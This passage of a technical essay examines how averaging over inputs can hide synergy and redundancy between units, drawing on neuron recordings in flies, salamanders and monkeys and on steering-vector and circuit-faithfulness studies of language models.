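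The formula is the same divergence as before, with the moment in the film as the target. Each moment has probability density $1/T$ before the event is observed and $r_E(t)/(T\bar r_E)$ afterwards, and the integral above is the divergence of the second density from the first. Brenner and colleagues also derive the formula for the stimulus itself. By Bayes' rule, $p(s\mid E)/p(s)=r_E/\bar r_E$, so the formula equals the divergence of the distribution of stimuli given the event from their overall distribution. DeWeese and Meister's measure gives the same value because all moments are equally likely beforehand.

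The method measures how much information an event carries about the stimulus, but not what that information is. It counts everything in the film that affects the event's timing, whether or not anyone has named it.

### Pairs of spikes in a fly

Brenner and colleagues applied the formula to H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion. They fixed a fly in place in front of a screen showing a pattern of vertical bars that jumped sideways at random, and repeated the same ten seconds of motion 350 times.

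A single spike from H1 carried 1.53 bits. H1 fired 37 spikes per second on average, so independent spikes would have carried about 56 bits per second. The whole sequence of spikes carried 75 bits per second, according to a separate estimate based on how reproducible the sequence was across repeats. Some of the information must therefore lie in combinations of spikes.

To find those combinations, the researchers treated two spikes with a given gap between them as one event and compared its information with that of two separate spikes. Pairs a few milliseconds apart carried up to about 130% more information than two separate spikes, or roughly 7 bits instead of 3. At intermediate gaps, pairs carried 10% to 20% less than the sum of the two spikes. Beyond 30 to 40 milliseconds, the spikes contributed independently.

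Very close pairs of spikes are informative partly because they are rare, as a neuron needs a moment to recover after each spike. But a rare event that occurred at random moments would carry no information about the stimulus. The researchers also found that the two spikes of a close pair moved together from one repeat to the next. The variance of the gap between them was less than a quarter of the sum of the variances of their arrival times. If the spikes were independent, the variance of the gap would equal that sum. The stimulus therefore determined the pair more precisely than either spike alone.

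### Pattern synergy

The same comparison works for units side by side. The pattern synergy of a joint state $(a,b)$ is its specific information minus that of its parts:

$$\Delta I(a,b)=I(a,b;Y)-I(a;Y)-I(b;Y).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are particular states, such as "active" and "silent". Averaged over all joint states, pattern synergy equals the whole-minus-sum score.

For "A but not B", that score is $+0.19$ bits. The average conceals large differences between patterns, and the choice of measure affects how large they are and even their sign:

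| Pattern | From specific information | From the drop in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=0$ | +1.58 bits | +1.19 bits |
| $a=0,\ b=1$ | −0.42 bits | −0.81 bits |
| $a=1,\ b=1$ | −0.21 bits | +0.19 bits |
| $a=0,\ b=0$ | −0.21 bits | +0.19 bits |
| Average | +0.19 bits | +0.19 bits |

By both measures, the first pattern is strongly synergistic and the second is redundant. The measures differ on the other two, so anyone who claims that a particular pattern is synergistic should state which measure they used. This problem does not arise with the film method, because all moments are equally common.

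### Spikes and silence in the retina

Earlier studies of the retina had found that nearby cells were mildly redundant on average. Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues (2011), in *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, examined what individual activity patterns contributed to that average. They placed pieces of retina on an array of electrodes and recorded from ganglion cells, whose spikes carry visual signals from the eye to the brain. They recorded 369 cells from five salamander retinas and 61 from four guinea pig retinas. They showed the retinas two kinds of artificial flicker and woodland film clips lasting 20 to 30 seconds, repeating each clip 100 to 150 times.

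Synchronous spikes, which many neuroscientists had suspected were special symbols in the neural code, were mostly redundant. In the salamander, a single spike carried 3.6 bits about the natural films, and a pair of spikes within 10 milliseconds of each other carried 5.3 bits, less than the sum of the two. For cells less than 200 micrometres apart, the pattern synergy of two synchronous spikes averaged $-1.1$ bits, with an extreme of $-4.1$ bits. (These figures do not subtract exactly because the average for single spikes gives every cell equal weight and the averages for pairs do not.) In guinea pigs, the average was $-0.41$ bits. Almost all of the few synergistic pairs combined an ON cell, which responds when light increases, with an OFF cell, which responds when it decreases.

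A salamander cell that stayed silent for 20 milliseconds provided 0.011 bits on average, about three hundred times less than a spike, as expected for cells that are silent most of the time. But *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes* reports that silence carries a significant amount of information in parts of the auditory pathway, where a silent neuron indicates that no recent sound fell in its frequency range.

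Yet a spike in one retinal cell combined with silence in another was often synergistic, and every cell had at least one partner whose silence added information. The synergy grew with the number of silent cells. For one spike and three silent cells, it averaged 0.50 bits in salamanders and 0.23 bits in guinea pigs, and it exceeded 2 bits in some groups. This synergy is the information carried by the whole pattern, minus that carried by the spike alone and that carried by the three silences as a group, so it excludes any synergy among the silent cells. Schneidman and colleagues had reported the same figures in a 2006 preprint.

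The values vary widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.33 bits. In salamanders, the 0.50 bits are only about a seventh of what a single spike carries by itself, so this is a much weaker kind of combination than XOR.

### Why silence can add information

The explanation is that one cell's silence can rule out some of the situations in which the other cell fires. Schneidman and colleagues describe this as a veto. Suppose that cell A fires throughout one quarter of a film and nowhere else, on every repeat. A spike from A then carries 2 bits. How much the silence of cell B adds depends on when B fires:

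| When B fires | A's spike | B's silence | Both | Pattern synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During half of A's firing time, on every repeat | 2 bits | 0.19 bits | 3 bits | +0.81 bits |
| Throughout A's firing time, but at random half the time | 2 bits | 0.05 bits | 2 bits | −0.05 bits |
| During an eighth of the film in which A is silent | 2 bits | 0.19 bits | 2 bits | −0.19 bits |

In the first row, counting only the spikes A fires while B is silent narrows A's firing time from a quarter of the film to an eighth. In the second, it discards half of A's spikes without changing which moments they indicate. In the third, it discards no spikes.

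In recordings under uniform flicker, pairs of cells of the same functional subtype had pattern synergies close to zero, as did pairs of ON and OFF cells. Synergy was common between cells that were similar but not the same, such as two subtypes of OFF cell with fast responses. The researchers also compared the average stimulus before all of cell A's spikes with the average before only the spikes A fired while cell B was silent. The more these averages differed, the greater the synergy, and this relationship accounted for most of the variation between pairs. B's silence therefore added the most information when it changed what A's spikes indicated about the stimulus, and not simply because it made the event rarer.

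A later neuron could detect such a pattern with only excitation from A and inhibition from B, much like an artificial neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$. Schneidman and colleagues point out that the cortex has circuits of this type, but they did not test whether the brain uses them to read the retina's patterns.

### Synergistic patterns in a redundant pair

Neuroscientists distinguish two reasons why cells fire together. One is that the same stimulus drives them both. The other is noise correlation, in which the cells vary together even across repeats of the same stimulus. The distinction matters because Brenner and colleagues showed that the average synergy of two responses is

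$$I(A;B\mid s)-I(A;B).$$

The first term measures how much the responses depend on each other when the stimulus is fixed. Without noise correlations, this term is zero, so the average cannot be positive, though the values for individual patterns can be.

The first pair of cells in the table above is an example. The film fully determines both cells, so they have no noise correlation.

| Pattern | Share of the film | Pattern synergy |
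|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 1/8 | −2.00 bits |
| A fires, B is silent | 1/8 | +0.81 bits |
| Both are silent | 3/4 | −0.19 bits |
| Average | | −0.29 bits |

The average of $-0.29$ bits correctly describes the pair as mildly redundant, but it hides the one pattern that is clearly synergistic.

Schneidman and colleagues found the same thing in a model of the retina. They simulated 100 cells that differed only in the direction each preferred in "stimulus space", and presented 50,000 random stimuli. A cell was more likely to fire the closer the stimulus lay to its preferred direction, and given the stimulus, the cells fired independently. Synchronous spikes were redundant or nearly independent. A spike from one cell paired with silence from the other was synergistic for almost all pairs with moderately different preferences, slightly redundant for pairs with nearly identical preferences, and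 independent for pairs with very different ones. The overall pattern held when they changed the noise level or the cells' selectivity. Overlapping preferences are therefore enough to make a spike and a silence synergistic, without any special circuitry.

The researchers concluded that synergistic and redundant patterns partly cancel when averaged ("largely cancel" in the preprint), which explains the mild redundancy found in earlier studies. The signs of the measured synergies support this, but neither version of the paper shows how much each pattern contributes to the average, so it is unclear how much of the synergy cancels.

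An artificial network without random components has no noise correlations, since the same input always produces the same activations. The average synergy between two of its units can never be positive if the target is the whole input. The average synergy can be positive if the target is a single property of the input, with XOR as the clearest case, because the units may still vary together among inputs that share the property.

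### The same effect in monkey cortex

*Combinatorial coding in neural populations* (Osborne, Palmer and colleagues, 2008) provides evidence from a different brain area, using recordings of 36 neurons in monkey area MT, which responds to visual motion. The original experimenters had recorded the neurons one at a time while dots moved in 13 directions, so Osborne and colleagues built artificial populations by drawing one trial from each neuron. These populations therefore had no noise correlations. The researchers also aligned the neurons' preferred directions to make the neurons look as redundant as possible.

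The researchers divided time into 8-millisecond windows and recorded which cells fired in each. In one group of nine cells, a spike from the first cell carried 0.44 bits about the direction of motion and the time since it began. The same spike combined with silence from the other eight carried 0.71 bits. Among patterns with exactly one spike, about 30% were significantly synergistic in groups of ten cells, compared with over 60% in groups of sixteen.

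Knowing which cells fired gave more than twice as much information as knowing how many did. This shows how much pooling similar units can lose, but it does not measure synergy, because a count also discards the information each cell carries alone. These cells preferred the same direction, so an analyst who looked only at their preferences would have called them redundant. Most of the extra information came from differences in the time course of their responses. The advantage disappeared when the researchers gave model cells identical time courses and tuning, but not when they added noise correlations of the strength usually found in the cortex.

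### Specificity and ambiguity

Synergy and redundancy can still cancel within a single pattern's score, as they did for the units with a shared bit and an XOR. Finn and Lizier, in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, try to separate them for each combination of pattern and target value. Pointwise information can be negative, which makes it hard to say how much of it two units share. They therefore write it as the difference between two quantities that are never negative:

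$$i(r;y)=\underbrace{\log_2\frac1{p(r)}}_{\text{specificity}}-\underbrace{\log_2\frac1{p(r\mid y)}}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Specificity is high for rare states, which rule out many possibilities. Ambiguity is high if the state is unusual for the target's actual value. In the linked-coins example, the unit is active on half of all inputs, so its activity has a specificity of 1 bit. If the property is present, the unit is active 80% of the time, so the ambiguity is 0.32 bits and specificity minus ambiguity is 0.68 bits. If the property is absent, the unit is active 20% of the time, so the ambiguity is 2.32 bits and the difference is $-1.32$ bits. Both differences match the earlier values.

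Finn and Lizier define the redundant specificity of two units as the smaller of their two specificities, and the redundant ambiguity as the smaller of their two ambiguities. Redundancy is the redundant specificity minus the redundant ambiguity. In the "A but not B" example, when $a=1$, $b=0$ and the target is 1, each unit's state has a specificity of 1 bit and no ambiguity, so each provides 1 bit, and together they provide 2. Subtracting the two individual contributions from the joint information gives zero, but the decomposition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

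The same pattern scored $+1.58$ bits with specific information. The results differ because the two measures assign different amounts of information to the single units. Given only $a=1$, the target could still be 0 or 1, and specific information averages over both possibilities to give 0.21 bits. Pointwise information uses only the target value that occurred, about which $a=1$ gives one bit.

This decomposition works well for a pair of units that take turns carrying information about a target. Suppose the target has two equally likely values. On every input, one of the units, chosen at random, shows the target's value, while the other is silent and gives no information about it. The units never provide the same information on the same input. Yet several definitions based on averages, including that of Bertschinger and colleagues, give half a bit of redundancy, half a bit of synergy and no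 unique information, because each unit has the same overall relationship to the target. Finn and Lizier's measure gives half a bit of unique information for each unit, which is surely the better description.

Finn and Lizier's rule does worse on the two visual neurons that respond to bars in different places. Each neuron's state rules out half of the four stimuli, so each has 1 bit of specificity and no ambiguity. The rule therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, which is the same error the minimum rule makes. This happens because Finn and Lizier deliberately compare how much probability two states rule out and disregard which alternatives those are. Their redundancy can also be negative if two units share misleading evidence.

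Scoring single patterns instead of averages therefore does not settle how to define redundancy, but the sign of a pattern's score is still useful. As with the average score, a positive value is a lower limit on synergy under any definition without negative terms, so one spike and three silences would have at least 0.50 bits of synergy on average. A negative value does not rule out synergy, so two synchronous spikes that score $-1.1$ bits could still have some.

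## How averaging over inputs cancels or dilutes an effect

Averaging over inputs can hide an effect through cancellation or dilution. An effect cancels when it is positive on some inputs and negative on others. The average can then be near zero even if the effect is large on every input. An effect is diluted when it occurs on only a few inputs, because the many inputs without it pull the average towards zero. Dilution can happen even if the measured quantity never changes sign.

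The choice of measure therefore matters. The specific information of a pattern is never negative, and neither is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a network's normal output and its output after an ablation. Averages of these quantities can be diluted, but they cannot cancel. Pattern synergy and the change in a logit after an ablation can be negative, so their averages can do both. (Synergy and redundancy can also cancel within a single pattern's score, but that has nothing to do with averaging.)

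### Two codes with the same averages

Suppose that two units, $A$ and $B$, carry a fair bit $Y$ in one of two ways:

- In the copy-or-XOR code, both units copy $Y$ on half of all inputs, showing 2 for $Y=0$ and 3 for $Y=1$. On the other half, each unit shows a random 0 or 1, and the XOR of the two is $Y$.
- In the turn-taking code, $A$ shows $Y$ on half of all inputs while $B$ is blank. On the other half, $B$ shows $Y$ while $A$ is blank.

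The usual averages are the same for both codes. Each unit carries 0.5 bits about $Y$, and the best guess from one unit is right 75% of the time. Removing either unit therefore leaves an accuracy of 75%. The pair carries 1 bit, so the whole-minus-sum score is $1-0.5-0.5=0$. The codes differ only when the analyst looks at individual patterns:

| Code | Inputs | $A$ | $B$ | Pair | Pattern synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
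| Copy-or-XOR | Both units copy $Y$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 bit |
| Copy-or-XOR | XOR of the units is $Y$ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | +1 bit |
| Turn-taking | $A$ shows $Y$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Turn-taking | $B$ shows $Y$ | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Strong redundancy and strong synergy cancel across inputs in the copy-or-XOR code, while the turn-taking code has no redundancy or synergy to cancel. The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues also fails to distinguish the two codes, because it assigns half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy to both. Those values are correct for the copy-or-XOR code but wrong for the turn-taking code.

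The retinal recordings suggested a milder version of this cancellation. Schneidman and colleagues also raised the possibility of dilution, since synergistic patterns might be too rare to affect the average much.

### Effects that change sign between inputs

XOR is also the simplest example of cancellation in an intervention. Suppose a network outputs the XOR of $a$ and $b$, and a researcher flips $a$ on every input. The output rises from 0 to 1 on half the inputs and falls from 1 to 0 on the other half. The mean change is 0, although the mean absolute change is 1. A ranking of units by mean effect would put $a$ at the bottom, even though flipping it changes the output on every input.

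The cancellation disappears if the researcher scores the probability of the correct answer instead of the raw output. Flipping $a$ then lowers the score by 1 on every input. Effects can still cancel with this kind of score, though. When Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads, for example, the prediction got worse on some tokens and better on others.

Steering provides the clearest evidence of sign changes in language models. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested it on 40 datasets of two-answer questions in which one answer showed a particular trait, such as sycophancy. For each question, they subtracted the model's activations with the other answer from its activations with the trait's answer, then averaged these differences to get the steering vector. They added the vector to the activations at strengths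 from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how much the model's preference for the trait's answer rose per unit of strength.

For every trait, this slope varied widely between questions. On some questions it was negative, so the vector pushed the model away from the trait. In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the questions. An average over the dataset would give only the net effect.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the trait's answer was labelled "A" and others when it was labelled "B", although the researchers had randomised the labels. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the preference for the trait and 2 to the preference for the letter A. The slope is then $+3$ when A is the trait's answer and $-1$ when B is. On a balanced dataset, the average slope is 1, which correctly estimates the push towards the trait, but the larger push towards A cancels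 out.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) later found similar reversals when comparing vectors trained with different types of prompt. Every type raised the mean preference for the intended answer, yet 29% to 43% of all samples moved in the opposite direction. For the six least steerable datasets, about half of the samples did.

Averaging also affects steering at an earlier stage, because the steering vector is itself an average of activation differences. If the differences for individual questions point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the resulting vector may suit few of the questions. In the 2025 experiments, the similarity between these differences predicted both the size of the steering effect and the share of samples that moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports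 that steering works better when the individual differences point in a similar direction to the vector and when the two classes of activation are well separated, both of which a researcher can check before steering.

### Cancellation in circuit analysis

Researchers who look for circuits usually score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much patching an edge would change the model's output. The score can be positive or negative, and many methods sum it over all token positions in a prompt. An edge that scores $+100$ at one position and $-95$ at another then gets a total of 5.

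Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much cancellation across positions changes the ranking of edges in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They ranked the edges once by adding signed scores over positions and then taking absolute values, which lets opposite signs cancel, and once by taking absolute values before adding. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings by the same method on different subsets of the data disagreed on only 3.9%.

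The same study measured a form of dilution, in which adding up scores favours edges with small effects at many positions over edges with a large effect at one. When the researchers ranked edges by their largest effect in each prompt instead of the sum, 17.5% of the top 1% changed, against 3.6% in the control. Most of the top edges stayed the same, so the loss was moderate.

Cancellation can also make a finished circuit look better than it is. Researchers test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. For the indirect-object circuit, the usual measure is the share of the logit difference between the two names that the circuit recovers. The original study reported 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examined single prompts and found that the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage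 points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore combine prompts where the circuit recovers too much of the difference with prompts where it recovers too little.

The order of averaging and dividing also affects the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.6. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives $3.6/4.1$, or 88%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 600%, which average 338%. The original study used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores for that study's circuit. Neither average shows that the circuit's logit difference is too small on one prompt and too large on the other.

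### Effects on rare inputs

As an example of dilution, suppose that two independent units are each active on about 3.2% of inputs, so that both are active on 1 input in 1,000, and that the target is whether both are active. When they are, the pattern carries 9.97 bits about the target and has a pattern synergy of 9.74 bits. Averaged over all inputs, the pair carries only 0.0114 bits, and the whole-minus-sum score is 0.0014 bits.

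Dilution and cancellation both contribute to that last figure. Weighting the pattern's synergy by its frequency reduces it from 9.74 bits to 0.0097 bits. The other patterns have small negative scores but are far more common, so they cancel most of what remains.

Other averages have the same problem. A probe that always predicts "absent" is right 99.9% of the time. If ablating a unit ruins the output whenever both units are active and changes nothing otherwise, the ablation's mean effect is a thousandth of its effect on those inputs. Taking absolute values does not help, because there are no effects of opposite sign to cancel. Dividing the mutual information by the target's entropy does help here, because the pair carries all 0.0114 bits of that entropy. But this works only because the target is as rare as the pattern. If the target were common and the pair mattered on only 1 input in 1,000,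 the pair's share of the entropy would be small too.

Model errors are a practical example of rare inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. Under mean ablation, the published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the remaining errors, the circuit gave the correct name, which made it more accurate at the task than the model itself.

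Weighted by frequency, these figures give an overall agreement of 98.8%. A circuit with the same performance on correct answers would score 98.6% if it reproduced none of the errors and 99.5% if it reproduced all of them. The overall score is therefore almost useless for judging how well a circuit explains errors. Three circuits found by automated methods also reproduced errors poorly, matching at most 41.7% of them, although the researchers had optimised these circuits to match the model's full output distribution.

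Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads that would restore the missing errors. Adding 63 pairs of heads and token positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors. The extended circuit matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts out of 26,000. Overall agreement therefore rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, and a researcher who used only that measure might well have discarded the extra heads.

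The rarity of errors explains why the average hides the circuits' failure to reproduce them, but it does not fully explain the failure itself. On a set of difficult science questions, 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit for a Gemma model were errors. Yet the circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced only 54.4% of the wrong choices, compared with 80.3% of the correct ones.

Part of that gap may arise because models tend to make errors on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. For a Llama model on the same questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all correct choices and 54.9% of the errors. It reproduced only 46.7% of the correct choices that were as close as the errors, so closeness accounted for the whole gap in this case. On the indirect-object task, a gap remained after the same correction.

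### Worst cases

Researchers can search for the inputs on which a circuit performs worst instead of averaging over inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, whose activations they inserted outside the circuit. They measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's output for all million pairs.

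| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python function descriptions | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year than a given one | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The circuit for predicting years held up best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. The indirect-object circuit often did worst on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

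This is not a clear case of dilution, though. The dataset had only eight equally common objects, so about an eighth of the prompts involved a kiss, and the circuit's mean divergence was already high. But the mean did not show where the worst failures occurred. The experiment was also harsher than the original tests, because the replacement prompts could change the object and place as well as the names.

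Zhang and colleagues' results give the romantic-context idea some indirect support. In their extended circuit, they replaced what the added heads had read from the object word with information from the word "snack", which restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Heads outside the published circuit can therefore use the object to influence which name the model chooses, but the experiment did not establish which property of the object matters.

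### Averages that merge different mechanisms

An average can also mislead when no effects cancel and none is especially rare. Circuit discovery usually averages each edge's score over a dataset before selecting edges. *Query Circuits* (2025) explains that the simplest methods then keep either a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges or all edges above a threshold. If half of the examples rely on one set of edges and half on another, the method may keep both sets, and the result looks like a single circuit.

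Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced this result on purpose. One of their datasets mixed equal numbers of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and measured faithfulness on each task. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

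| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit performs well on both tasks, even though the addition circuit fails on the box task and the box circuit fails on the addition task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

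The same can happen within what researchers regard as one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. Those 7 pairs are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms, because when only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may contain the other.

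The researchers propose grouping examples before averaging. They described each example by the edges that mattered for it, clustered similar examples, and looked for a circuit in each cluster. As a control, they split the examples at random. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the clusters separated the two variants well. In four of them, different circuits clearly covered different variants, while random splits showed a boundary in two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting, so clustering appears to detect only the clearest differences.

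### The case for averaging

Results for individual inputs are noisy, and some of the differences between them are meaningless. Edge scores can be very unstable. When *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed the patching method and combined scores with a median instead of a sum, the resulting circuit for the task with years and the reference circuit shared only 8.6% of their combined edges.

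Differences between circuits may also have no effect on what they compute. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but these did not appear specialised, because each circuit's distinctive edges also helped with the other tokens. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with equally common tokens also produced different circuits.

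Finding no specialisation would mean little if the method could not detect it. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the method detected the difference. It could still have missed very small differences in the copying task, or differences between token positions.

These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues. Both studies tested circuits on inputs other than those used to find them. The circuits often failed to transfer when the structure or content of the prompts changed, but not when only token frequency changed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for every indirect-object prompt. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, those circuits fall into recurring families. Such families are good candidates for separate mechanisms, but a difference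 in edges is not enough to establish that the mechanisms are separate.

Averages also protect against cherry-picking. Suppose a unit has no effect, but each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 inputs, the mean will usually lie within 0.06 of zero. The largest value will typically be above 3, and a researcher who presented only that input could make the unit look important. The risk grows when the researcher can also choose among hundreds of units.

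If an effect has the same sign and a similar size on most inputs, the mean describes it well and can be estimated from far fewer inputs than the extremes can. The mean is also the right measure of the total effect over a population of inputs. A steering vector with a positive mean effect on a trait raises that trait overall, even if it is unreliable for a particular question.

### Summaries that keep the lost information

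Researchers can report an average together with a summary that would reveal cancellation or dilution:

| Summary | Reveals cancellation | Reveals dilution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute effect | Yes | No | Noise makes it positive |
| Distribution of effects | Yes | If the sample includes the rare inputs | Harder to compare across many units |
| Worst case or high percentile | Not by itself | If the sample includes the rare inputs | Sensitive to outliers and sample size |
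| Scores by subgroup | If the groups separate the signs | If a group isolates the rare inputs | Someone must choose the groups |

Noise alone raises the mean absolute effect above zero. For a unit with no effect and a noise level of 1, it would be about 0.8. Researchers should therefore compare it with the value for a unit or intervention known to do nothing.

If an effect occurs on 1 input in 1,000, a random sample needs about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including even one of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the 96th percentile of a sample of 1,282 independent inputs gives an upper limit on the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence. A limit on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a much narrower margin between the two percentiles, takes 31,236 inputs. No such sample can put a limit on the true worst case, because a worse input may always be missing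 from it.

Finding effects in subgroups takes less data if the researcher already knows which subgroups to check. Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing prompts by whether the full model answers correctly before evaluating any circuit, then reporting agreement for both groups. Reporting only the gap between the groups can mislead, because a drop in agreement on correct answers can look like an improvement. For the circuit that handles Python function descriptions, changing the ablation method reduced the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mostly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

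For units that work in combination, even the full distribution of effects can be insufficient if the researcher examines each unit separately. In both the copy-or-XOR code and the turn-taking code, removing $A$ costs nothing on half of the inputs and reduces accuracy from 100% to 50% on the other half. The same is true of $B$. The distributions for single units are therefore identical, and the codes differ only in which inputs the losses fall on:

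| Code | Inputs | Loss without $A$ | Loss without $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-or-XOR | Both units copy $Y$ | 0 points | 0 points |
| Copy-or-XOR | XOR of the units is $Y$ | 50 points | 50 points |
| Turn-taking | $A$ shows $Y$ | 50 points | 0 points |
| Turn-taking | $B$ shows $Y$ | 0 points | 50 points |

To tell the codes apart, a researcher has to keep the result for each input and compare the two units on the same inputs.

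## Testing by intervention whether joint information drives behaviour

Measures of synergy and redundancy describe what an observer could learn from a group of units, but the network may not use that information. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent fair bits and the network's output is $a$. The pair carries one bit of synergy about the XOR of $a$ and $b$, but the network does not use the XOR to compute its output.

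To find unused information, researchers can check whether the information and the correct output occur together on the same inputs, or they can change the units and see whether the output changes accordingly. Neuroscientists developed the first method for recordings from animals. The second is much easier in artificial networks, where a researcher can set any unit to any value.

### Intersection information

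Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* that a neural code should include only features of neural activity that carry sensory information and that the animal uses to act on that information. In one of their examples, an animal sees a green or a blue stimulus and must move left or right. Two neurons both fire early for green and late for blue, so the sum of their spike times, $r_1+r_2$, indicates the colour. But the circuit that makes the choice has no access to the time the stimulus appeared, so it can use only the difference, $r_1-r_2$. The pair carries information about both the stimulus and the choice, but the difference is unrelated to the colour, so it doesn't help the animal choose correctly.

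Averages over trials can hide this. Suppose the animal also uses a third feature, the number of spikes, which does depend on the colour. As the task gets harder, the animal makes more errors, and so does a decoder that reads the colour from the spike times. The two accuracy curves look alike, although the animal never uses the colour information in the spike times. Single trials reveal the difference, because the animal is no more likely to choose wrongly when the spike times point to the wrong colour.

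Panzeri and colleagues call this overlap intersection information. Its simplest measure is the share of trials on which the decoder and the animal are both right. If each is right on 80% of trials, both will be right on 64% if their errors are independent, and on 80% if they always err on the same trials.

This measure depends on the choice of decoder. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, replaced it with one based on partial information decomposition. For a stimulus $S$, a neural response $R$ and a choice $C$, they define

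$$I_{\text{II}}(S;R;C)=\min\{\,SI(C:\{S;R\}),\ SI(S:\{R;C\})\,\}.$$

The first term is the redundant information that the stimulus and the response carry about the choice. The second is the redundant information that the response and the choice carry about the stimulus. Both terms use Bertschinger and colleagues' definition of redundancy.

The first term is not enough by itself because of mechanistic redundancy. Suppose the stimulus is blue half of the time, an "alertness" neuron is independently active half of the time, and the animal goes right only when both happen. The stimulus and the neuron then have 0.31 bits of redundant information about the choice, although the neuron carries no information about the stimulus. The second term is zero, so the minimum is zero too.

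Intersection information cannot exceed the information that the response carries about the stimulus or about the choice, or that the stimulus and choice carry about each other. If the network outputs $a$, the pair therefore has no intersection information about the XOR. If the network outputs the XOR, the pair has 1 bit but each unit alone has none, so a search through single units would miss it.

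Pica and colleagues measured intersection information in 299 neurons from rats telling textures apart with their whiskers. Spike timing and spike rate each carried about 0.009 bits of information about the texture, but about 80% of the timing information was intersection information, compared with 30% of the rate information. In mice locating sounds, the figures were 24% for auditory cortex and 73% for posterior parietal cortex, with wide margins of error. *MINT*, a toolbox for analysing neural recordings, also applies the measure to whole populations of neurons.

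A neuron can have intersection information without affecting the choice, for example if it receives a copy of a signal that affects the choice by another route. Both papers therefore treat the measure as a way to find candidates for intervention. If a researcher sets the neuron's activity independently of everything else, any remaining link between that activity and the choice must come from the neuron's influence.

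### The interaction effect

Removing one unit can show that a network uses it, but not that it uses it in combination with another. That takes four runs on the same input. If $f$ is the score of interest, the interaction effect of $A$ and $B$ is

$$f(\text{both intact})-f(A\text{ removed})-f(B\text{ removed})+f(\text{both removed}).$$

This equals the loss from removing $A$, plus the loss from removing $B$, minus the loss from removing both. For two active units that a researcher ablates by setting them to zero:

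| Output | Both intact | $A$ removed | $B$ removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
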